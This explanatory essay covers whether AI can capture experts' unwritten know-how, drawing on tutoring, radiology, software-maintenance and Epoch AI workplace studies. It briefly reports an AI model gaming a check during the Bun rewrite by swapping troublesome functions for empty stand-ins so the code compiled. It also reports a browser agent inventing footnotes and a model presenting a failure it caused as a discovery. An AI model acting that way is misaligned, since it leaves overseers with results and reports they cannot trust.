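The customer-support assistant learned from good agents' chats, but nobody got a written account of what those agents did. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave a model similar records from maths tutoring and asked it to write such an account. The model's guidance improved replies to pupils more than guidance drawn from interviews with expert teachers. Cho and colleagues say this supports Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell, but their results justify a more modest conclusion.

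The chats come from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who collected 700 excerpts from online tutoring of American primary-school pupils. Each excerpt ends in a pupil's mistake and is paired with the novice tutor's reply and the reply an experienced teacher would have given instead. In one, a pupil answers that Mike, who has four cookies and eats three, has ten left. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The teacher suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

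### Asking teachers how they do it

Researchers have long tried to draw out people's expertise by asking them about it. *BC Protocol* (2026) lists methods from the 1980s and 1990s, when engineers built "expert systems" that applied if-then rules taken from specialists. The engineers interviewed experts with set questions, had them think aloud while working, or went back over difficult decisions with them afterwards. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) describes another technique, in which a person looks at three examples and explains how two are alike and differ from the third.

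Wang and colleagues worked with four teachers over several months. Two of them rewrote novices' replies to be more useful and caring, then met a researcher every week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The result was a method with three steps, which the other two teachers tried out:

1. Infer the type of error, such as a guess, a careless slip or a nearly right idea.
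2. Choose a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.
3. Identify the purpose of that strategy, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the pupil.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues had other teachers rate replies against the original tutor's on a scale from −2 to 2, without knowing who had written them. The experts' replies averaged 1.02, and those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, averaged 0.51 without guidance. GPT-4's average rose to 0.84 when it went through the three steps and made its own choices, but fell to 0.26 when the researchers made the choices at random, so the method helped only if the choices suited the pupil.

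### Inferring the method from their replies

Cho and colleagues used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, instead of interviews. They gave it 320 of the chats and told it to compare the novices' replies with the experts' and work out the experts' decisions step by step. The model could not have copied the teachers' three steps, because its training data ended about two weeks before Wang and colleagues published them.

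GPT-4o produced eight instructions. A tutor should identify the mistake, acknowledge the pupil's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check the pupil's understanding, and end with praise. For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4o write one set of guidance without seeing any chats, and another that was based on the chats but limited to three steps.

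They then ran two studies. In one, GPT-4o replied to mistakes in 122 new chats and also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the other, 456 people who had never tutored maths each replied to five mistakes. For this study, the researchers averaged the usefulness and caring scores, then subtracted the novice's average from the expert's for the same mistake, so a smaller gap means the novice did better.

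| Guidance | Model's gain over no guidance | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Experts' three steps | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's, without chats | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's, from chats, three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o's, from chats, any number of steps | 0.716 | −0.088 |

The eight instructions did best in both studies. They raised the model's score by 0.246 points more than the experts' account did, and novices who received them scored about as well as the experts. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between these novices and the experts runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the novices may have been somewhat worse. The difference of 0.517 points between the two groups of novices is better established, but it is small compared with the differences between individual replies. In a simpler analysis, the type of guidance explained only about 1% of the variation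 in the gap.

The fourth row of the table weakens the claim in the paper's title. When GPT-4o had to fit its findings into three steps, its guidance was not significantly better than the experts' account in either study. The experts' account also had three steps, with long lists of options under each. Some of its disadvantage may therefore come from how the researchers formatted it rather than from anything the teachers were unable to say. Cho and colleagues did not test a one-page guide for beginners written by teachers.

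### How much of the gain was teaching skill

The replies improved mostly in how caring they were. Novices' replies scored 0.818 points higher on caring with the eight instructions than with the experts' account, with no significant difference in usefulness. The model's own replies gained 0.448 points on caring and 0.170 on usefulness, though the gain in usefulness could be due to chance.

Two of the eight instructions are to be encouraging, and one of those is to start that way. About 60% of the novices' replies under this guidance opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the experts' account, encouraging the pupil is one of about ten strategies, and a beginner can easily skip it.

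The teachers had been able to say that tutors should encourage pupils, and GPT-4o turned this into an instruction that a beginner could follow every time. That is useful for training, but it is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and many people had already written it down. Cho and colleagues also tried general teaching tips from the websites of two American colleges, and GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with these tips as with the eight instructions.

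The chats did contribute something about teaching maths. Replies written with the eight instructions were 0.4 to 0.6 points more useful than those written with the general tips. When GPT-4o could search all 420 training chats instead of reading 320, its guidance also scored higher than the tips overall. But the teachers' own account scored about as well on usefulness, so the study offers little evidence that the model found teaching skill that the teachers could not express.

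The scoring is another weakness, since GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies in the first study and marked them. Eight human tutors checked a sample of 40 replies. Overall, their ranking agreed fairly well with the model's (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it agreed more closely on caring (0.79) than on usefulness (0.54). The human check therefore supports the usefulness scores less, and usefulness probably matters more for whether a child learns the maths.

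GPT-4o also rated its own guided replies 0.675 points above the experts' replies, and rated the experts' replies only about 0.04 above its own unguided ones. In Wang and colleagues' study, human raters had scored the experts well above unguided GPT-4. The two studies used different models and scales, and Cho and colleagues marked down replies that gave away the answer, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, a novice who matches the experts on GPT-4o's scores might not match them on teachers' ratings. Neither study tested whether pupils learned more.

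Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, also did better with guidance derived from the chats than with the experts' account. But they did about as well with guidance they wrote without seeing any chats. They had probably learned enough about teaching from pretraining, since people have published a great deal about teaching arithmetic. The older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku did better with the experts' account than with any guidance it wrote itself. Even a strong model would need records or interviews to learn a company's private procedures.

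As in customer support, the chats held nearly all the information the expert had. But the maths problem was sometimes on a shared whiteboard that the chat log didn't capture, and Cho and colleagues had to drop 158 of their 280 test chats because the problem wasn't clear from the text.

### Questioning employees one by one

Few companies have their know-how in one set of chats. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) describe it as scattered across software systems, documents meant for human readers, and expertise that nobody has written down. They add that documents seldom allow an AI system to trace why somebody made a decision. Their position paper does not measure how common the problem is.

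An AI system could gather tacit knowledge by questioning employees. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent (a model that chooses its own next steps) to find out what the columns in a company's data table mean. It starts with junior employees to avoid bothering their bosses. After each answer, it rewrites its description of the table, scores the description from 0 to 10, lists what is missing, and either asks another question or moves on. If an employee names a colleague who might know more, the agent questions that colleague next.

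Zuin and colleagues tested the agent in 864 simulations of companies with 20, 75 or 200 employees. At the start of each, one employee knew everything about the table. The facts then spread between colleagues like an infection, with each person becoming less likely to pass a fact on as time went by:

β(t) = β₀e^(−γt)

Here β₀ is the initial rate of passing on a fact and γ sets how quickly that rate falls. When the spreading stopped, each employee knew some of the facts or none, and the agent had to piece the facts together. In companies of 200 employees, the agent made 36 contacts on average and reached the employee who knew everything in 14% of runs. It could often produce a good description without that person, which would help a firm whose only specialist has left.

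Zuin and colleagues' main result is "full-knowledge recall" in 94.9% of the simulations. This means only that the final description mentioned every column, and the agent knew the columns from the start. A model that compared the descriptions with the originals gave them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.65 for coherence. The agent slightly overrated its work, giving its final descriptions an average of 7.43 out of 10 before it could see the originals and 6.75 afterwards.

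OpenAI's GPT-4o mini also simulated the employees, with each one's knowledge written into its instructions. The simulation therefore tests whether an agent can find relational knowledge that people can state, but not know-how that they can't put into words. A real employee might also have forgotten the detail or be too busy to answer. Zuin and colleagues have begun using the agent with real staff at Kunumi, the company where they work, and report better documentation, but these results are preliminary.

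Real employees may also refuse to let AI systems reuse their work. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had 61 professionals do simulated work tasks, such as handling a confidential complaint about a manager. The participants then decided whether others in an organization could reuse what they had produced. They were less willing to allow reuse by an AI system than by a human professional, and they worried about losing control and being replaced. Those who allowed AI to reuse their work shared their conversations less often than their finished work or written reasoning. This is a problem for Cho and colleagues' method, which depends on conversations. Participants expected to be more willing if they kept some control and received credit.

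### Labels that record only the verdict

A firm can have plenty of records from willing experts without having their skill. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, 2021) spent 11 months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital, watching managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, decide whether to adopt five AI tools. The tools analysed medical images to estimate a child's bone age, outline brain tumours, sort chest X-rays by urgency, and look for breast cancer on mammograms and ultrasound scans.

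Developers train such tools on labelled examples and call the labels "ground truth", meaning the answers they treat as correct. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives an example from hiring, where each record of a past candidate's education and experience is labelled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". Developers then test how often the tool agrees with labels it has not seen. On a common measure of this agreement, where 1 is perfect, the bone-age tool had scored 0.989.

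When the managers tried the five tools on the hospital's own cases, all five disappointed them. One manager complained that the brain-tumour tool's outline "takes half the scalp with it". To find out why, the managers began to ask how experts had produced the labels. For the mammogram tool, radiologists had read each image without the patient's earlier images, so that people and machine would have the same information. In ordinary practice, the profession regards failing to look at earlier images as malpractice. (Lebovitz and colleagues also list biopsy results as this tool's ground truth, so these readings may have served mainly to compare the tool with people.) The ultrasound tool used only two cropped images and none of the patient's clinical details.

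Lebovitz and colleagues call the recorded answer "know-what" and the practice of reaching it "know-how". A radiologist might compare this year's mammogram with last year's, consider the patient's history and order an ultrasound scan before deciding. The label records only the decision. The model never receives the rest, as with the claims handler's unlogged calls. It may still learn to predict the label well from the image, perhaps through fine patterns that people miss. But if the decisive evidence was in last year's image, the model can't learn it from this year's.

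The tutoring chats were different because the teacher's reply was itself the skilled work. They gave GPT-4o the pupil's mistake, the teacher's response to it, and a novice's reply showing what a less skilled person would have done. A log of the same lessons that recorded only "mistake corrected" would have been of very little use. Before training a model on its records, a firm should therefore check whether they include what the expert looked at and did, or only what the expert concluded.

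A developer can solve part of the hospital's problem by adding earlier images and clinical details to the data, but radiologists often disagree about the right answer even when they have the same information. When the managers examined a tumour outline that their own specialist had drawn as the correct answer, they found patchy areas and argued about how they would have drawn it. Several standards exist for outlining tumours, and they give different results. This part of the know-how is collective, because only the profession can decide which outline counts as acceptable. Some of the tools' apparent failures in the hospital's trials may therefore have been disagreements between experts.

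Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that human experts must make the final decision where the underlying science is very uncertain. This works best when the expert has information the tool lacks. A radiologist adds new evidence by checking a result against earlier images and the patient's history, but mostly adds a second opinion by looking only at the same cropped image. That opinion can also be wrong; Lebovitz and colleagues cite estimates that diagnostic errors affect 10% to 20% of cases.

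All five tools were ready, judging by their published scores. But the managers' own trials left them unsure about both breast-cancer tools, so they went further only with the other three. They accepted mistakes from the chest X-ray tool because it only moved urgent-looking cases up the queue, and a radiologist still made every diagnosis. They kept the brain-tumour tool, despite its poor outlines, because they thought their existing way of measuring tumours was even worse.

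## Large software projects and their unwritten rules

Programmers leave much fuller records than radiologists do. A large project usually keeps its code, every past change to it, and much of the discussion about those changes. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued that such records can never be complete. He thought a program exists in its builders' understanding, which he called their theory of the program, and that its code and documents are by-products.

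His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The first group gave the second its annotated code, a long written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Even so, in several major cases the second group proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity and ignored facilities it already had, which the documents discussed at length. The first group spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

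According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the outside world, justify why the part is as it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He says a program dies when the team with this understanding breaks up, even if it still runs. New programmers can learn the theory only by working closely with people who have it, much as Collins says of collective knowledge. Naur calls reviving a dead program from its documents alone "strictly impossible".

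This strong claim rests on a few stories, some of them second-hand. The second group may have read the documents badly. Naur also argues that nobody can write down rules for recognizing when a new demand resembles an old one, any more than for recognizing a face. But a model might learn to recognize such resemblances without rules, as with Polanyi's faces. Naur's argument can be tested. If he is right, an AI system that has only the records should often write changes that work but fit the project badly, and it should help least where the maintainers (the people responsible for a project's code) know most.

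### A trial with developers who knew their projects

The best early evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

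Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

Developers often told the researchers that the tools lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. One compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd backward-compatibility case, but found it very hard to give the model that sort of background. Developers also lost more time on kinds of task they knew well. The AI could be very useful on unfamiliar ones, and in one case it found a helper function in the project's tests that the developer hadn't known existed.

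These findings fit Naur's account, but they also fit other explanations. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: the AI's lack of project knowledge, the developers' overconfidence in AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, and the tools' unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. One developer reported that the tool edited random parts of a long file, which is a more basic problem than lacking knowledge of the project's customs. And when an expert can already do a task quickly, any tool can save only a little time. The trial can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show how much of the 19% slowdown came from the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge.

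The models in that trial are long out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both 95% intervals include no effect, with the one for returning developers running from 38% less time to 9% more.

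METR considers these figures unreliable because of who took part and what they worked on. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and 2 with AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the missing tasks were mostly those where AI helps most, so the true saving was probably larger. That is likely, but developers held back tasks based on how much they expected AI to help, and in the first trial such expectations were badly wrong.

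### Rewriting half a million lines in 11 days

By mid-2026, AI agents were doing work on large programs that few teams would have attempted by hand. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to move Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Memory mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. He ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once for 11 days, which cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

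It was unusually clear what the new program should do. Bun's tests contained more than a million checks and were written in neither Zig nor Rust, so they worked equally well on the old version and the new one. Most remaining questions could be settled by reading the old code, because Sumner wanted a nearly literal translation. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. One copy of Claude then translated each file, and two others looked for faults in the result.

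Sumner mostly supervised the process instead of correcting the code by hand. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions so that the copies of Claude reviewing the code would reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before accepting the new version, he confirmed that the tests were actually running and read much of the new code alongside the old.

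The rewrite still introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line both carried out a necessary step and checked its result. The Rust version dropped the whole line from the copies users received, though it still worked in the developers' copies. In another case, Claude left in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Even a million checks had not covered these cases. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

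GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, similarly rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the company could not have afforded the rewrite before AI agents. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. Unlike Sumner, who replaced everything at once, GitHub replaced its software in 128 batches over about 14.5 weeks and kept releasing new versions meanwhile. It also used automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

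Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) quotes a more careful account from Toub, who says that a single developer did most of the work while the rest of the team kept extending the software. The people who understood the program were therefore still around.

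The same was true of Bun, so neither project tests whether a model could revive a program whose builders have gone. Sumner chose a literal translation partly so that his colleagues could still maintain the code, which kept their theory of the program useful. But the models evidently recovered enough from the code and tests to reproduce the behaviour of a very large program. To do this, they seldom needed to know why its builders wanted it to behave that way.

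### Twice as many changes, a third more releases

Most programming changes what a program does, so there is no old version to copy. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly.

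AI may not have caused all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they took up AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a gain of about 46%. The first use of AI raised output by roughly 12%, and the rest came as developers used it more. Adopting AI raised output by an average of 44% in projects created since 2022. The estimate for older projects was only 12%, which could be due to chance. Older projects probably have more unwritten rules, so a smaller gain there would fit both Naur and the METR trial. But they also use older technology, and the study can't fully separate the two effects.

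By the end of the period, the company had 3.1 times as many changes to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 39% of changes at first and 21% by the end. Throughout, they approved about half of all changes without comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of changes with traceable AI use than of other changes, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes with traceable AI use as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes.

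The steady rate of reversals at the company He and colleagues studied could mean that the lost reviews had caught few serious errors. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully and found nothing to say. But reversals are a poor measure of the damage Naur described, because the compiler in his example decayed over about ten years through additions that nobody had reason to reverse at the time. When He and colleagues looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after a change, they also found no sign of trouble, but they acknowledge that their measures miss maintainability.

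AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write far more than the number of products they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared over 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Those who used every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180%. They worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

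Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that still has to follow the coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that work. In a simple version of such a model, with code X and human work H equally important and both starting at 1, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

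Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. (The equal weights are for illustration and don't come from the study.)

This doesn't prove that the human steps improve the software, because a release can wait just as long for a check that is only a formality as for a useful one. Counting releases may also miss some progress, because a team that publishes once a month can put more into each release.

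### Why maintainers refuse code that works

Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to a project. In early results from several projects in the METR trial, Becker and colleagues found that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and working alone often got the core of a task right, but typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A maintainer would have had to finish the work or send it back.

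Studies reviewed by He and colleagues found that projects accept agents' changes less often than people's. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, changes labelled as AI-written were accepted about as often as the same developer's other changes that month. Employees may have submitted only AI work they were willing to take responsibility for, and safer changes may also have been more likely to get the label.

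Most of the defects that Becker and colleagues list involve relational knowledge. A project can write down its style rules and have a program enforce them. A comment can protect an odd line that keeps older versions working, though a test that fails if the line disappears is better. A model can search the project's history to find where similar edits went, and old discussions often contain the reasons for a strange design. Newer models can do much more of this searching than those of early 2025. If only one maintainer knows the reason, the model needs that person to explain it.

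Maintainers also reject some changes because of what they want the project to become. They may turn down a new feature that works correctly because they would have to maintain it for years, or because they want the program to stay small. This knowledge is collective, so past refusals can help a model predict such a decision but can't determine it.

Sumner's choice of Rust was a decision of this kind. He could have kept Zig and imposed strict rules for handling memory, which had been the plan until he tried the new model. He disliked that option because the code would have been awkward to write and still not as safe as Rust. Claude might well have recommended Rust if he had asked, but the team would still have had to decide whether it wanted to work in that language for years.

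### Which changes a maintainer should read

Reading all of Bun's new code closely would have used up most of the time the AI saved. At 500 lines an hour, a million lines would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. For a translation or cleanup that should not change behaviour, maintainers can help more by improving the tests, reading the instructions given to the AI, and comparing samples of old and new code. The faults in Bun suggest choosing samples where the tests are weak, such as size limits and differences between the developers' version and the one users receive.

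A maintainer should read any change to the tests, because a wrong test can let wrong code pass indefinitely. A maintainer should also read changes to what users rely on, including new features, stored data and support for older versions. These changes often involve choices about the project's future, and they can be hard to undo once other people's software depends on them.

Additions like those that spoiled Naur's compiler are harder to find, since they may pass every test and affect no user at first. An AI reviewer could check each change for code that duplicates something the project already has, and pass doubtful cases to a person who knows the design. The model can search a million lines, so the maintainer would have only a narrow question to consider.

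He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, and to track which code people no longer read. Reviewers also learn how the program works, so a team that stops reading part of its code gradually loses the understanding it needs to decide what should happen to it. It may be worth having someone read a few changes there every month, even if they never find a bug.

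## Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Maintainers judge code partly by what they want their project to become, and office workers judge reports and charts in much the same way. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested whether leading models could meet its own standards. It gave them tasks from its staff's regular work and graded the results as it would an employee's.

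### One researcher's three tasks

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, made the first attempt in February. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he describes three tasks from his work, all of which the models failed. For one, he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site ran, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. For another, ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text of an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack but made up the footnotes.

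Unlike those two failures, the remaining task had much to do with unwritten know-how. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the results of a forecasting survey, pointed it to Epoch's earlier articles for style, and asked for an article. The draft had no graphs, skipped some of the survey's questions and offered unsupported explanations. Ho then gave about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The model added graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and he decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch.

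Ho thought the model had too little information about his preferences, and that supplying it shouldn't be very hard. If he was right, the missing know-how was relational. But his forty comments had already supplied much of that information and the article was still poor, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. He gave AI a 5% chance of writing such articles to his liking by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by about the start of 2029.

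### Eleven tasks and a rubric

Epoch published a larger test in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. Each model attempted every task once, with no human help.

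Epoch graded the models' work against rubrics, which list the things a good result must do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a model's score as the share of rubric items its output met. The items are those Epoch would use to evaluate an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, and those with downloadable weights struggled even with well-defined tasks.

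A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because it may have met the easy items and missed the hard ones, and somebody still has to find and fix each mistake. Hong and colleagues say that if a person had submitted any of these outputs, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

That is a strict standard, since people's first drafts get sent back too, and Ho says he usually receives many comments on his own. A new employee can also ask a colleague what the boss dislikes, which is how most people pick up relational knowledge, but the models had nobody to ask. Some of the missing 35% may therefore be know-how they would have learned from one short conversation.

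The choice of files also affects the score. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested agents in a simulated company. They met 76.7% of the criteria when experts had built the environment around the task, but 68.0% when they had to work with everything the employee could see. An expert who picks out the relevant files has already done part of the job, so the model's score partly reflects the expert's know-how.

Epoch also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Even if models fail every task in Epoch's test, they may be able to do tasks that Epoch has removed.

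### Two models with the same index score

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results in November for six recent models, including the two newer ones in its title. None met the employee standard on any task. In hand grading, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A week earlier, Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, beating the previous high of 169 by GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so models that tie on the index could still differ a lot on work that is hard to grade.

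Epoch's unwritten standards can't explain this gap by themselves if both models had the same materials. Either Fable 5.2 is better at open-ended work in general, or its training happened to make its work closer to Epoch's tastes. Chance may also have played a part. October's set had only 11 tasks, so two disastrous attempts by one model would be enough to open a 17-point gap.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks the models differently from Epoch AI's test of its own work, placing GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. A company choosing between the two models would learn more by trying both on a few of its own tasks than from either ranking.

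Fable 5.1 scored 65% in October, and Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November. If the tasks and the strictness of the grading stayed the same, much of what Fable 5.1 lacked was not private knowledge about Epoch, because a stronger model did better without being told more. Such knowledge could still account for some of the 18 points Fable 5.2 missed.

Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data center. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an example of this type of work, an estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. A contractor can produce such an estimate from a clear brief, and a staff member can then check it against the evidence and interpret it. This is probably why the models came closest to an employee's level on this task, though they still fell short of it.

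### What the models were missing

Hong found that the models repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. Each problem could come from an in-house standard that nobody gave the model, from a general weakness, or from a lack of the judgement people form by working in a group.

**Reusing existing ideas.** Epoch could easily write down part of what a model needs to avoid repeating ideas, such as a list of the projects it has already published, tried or dropped. But models also struggle to invent things when no organization's taste is involved. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite experiments that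 used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The score depended on how well the technique worked, not on anyone's opinion of it, so this looks mainly like a general weakness.

Judgement formed in a group may matter too. Most new ideas are not worth pursuing, and researchers learn which ones are by arguing with colleagues. Which ideas are worth pursuing also changes as a field develops. Epoch's results can't show how much of the problem comes from lacking this judgement. Giving the models a full list of past projects would at least show whether they repeat ideas because they don't know those ideas have been used.

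**Relying on first attempts.** This is the easiest problem to address with written instructions. An organization can tell a model to make three versions and keep the best, or build revision into the process. The Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects, included a revision step. A second AI agent criticized each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

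With this arrangement, human judges considered Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent at the test's launch had managed 2.5%. The underlying models had also improved, so these figures don't show how much the criticism helped. Revision helps only if the reviser can tell which version is better. Ho's forty comments are a reason for caution, since his model revised its article twice and introduced new faults as it fixed old ones.

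GPT-6 Astra missed the key findings of a pilot experiment. It gave the models it was testing too small a token budget (a limit on how much text they could process or produce), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A careful experimenter at any organization would have suspected the token limit first, so the mistake shows a general weakness rather than a lack of knowledge about Epoch.

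The evidence on charts is harder to interpret. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its style and asked for a graphic, and the model crammed in too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. The rule "leave out what the reader doesn't need" must appear many times in the model's training data, but it is harder to decide what a particular reader doesn't need. A designer may have learned this from years of colleagues' comments and readers' misunderstandings, which would make the skill collective. But a good freelancer who had never worked at Epoch might also have made a clean chart, in which case the model simply lacked design skill. Giving the same examples to a few outside designers would help settle which explanation is right.

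The models regularly preferred their own output to human work that Epoch judged better. They might have had a different but defensible taste, though the crowded chart makes that less convincing. A model that merely didn't know Epoch's standards would also probably pick the human version fairly often by chance. A regular preference for its own work suggests that a model judges by the same standards that produced the work, in which case it can't detect the work's flaws. In the maths-tutoring study, GPT-4o similarly scored its own guided replies above those of experienced teachers.

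Epoch had to make its house standards explicit to write the rubrics, so it could give a model the rubric in advance and see how much its score rises. A large rise would suggest that the missing knowledge was relational. If the score hardly changed, the model would lack either general skill or the judgement to apply the rubric's items. For example, somebody applying the item "the chart makes one clear point" (an invented example) still has to decide whether the point is clear.

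Epoch's standard is also that of one small organization. In July it was planning to grow from roughly 30 people to 70, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Newcomers would then outnumber the people who set the standard, and what counts as a good Epoch chart may well change. Because Epoch did the grading, the scores measure whether work satisfies Epoch, not whether its readers would have noticed the difference.

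### Simulated workdays with a written handbook

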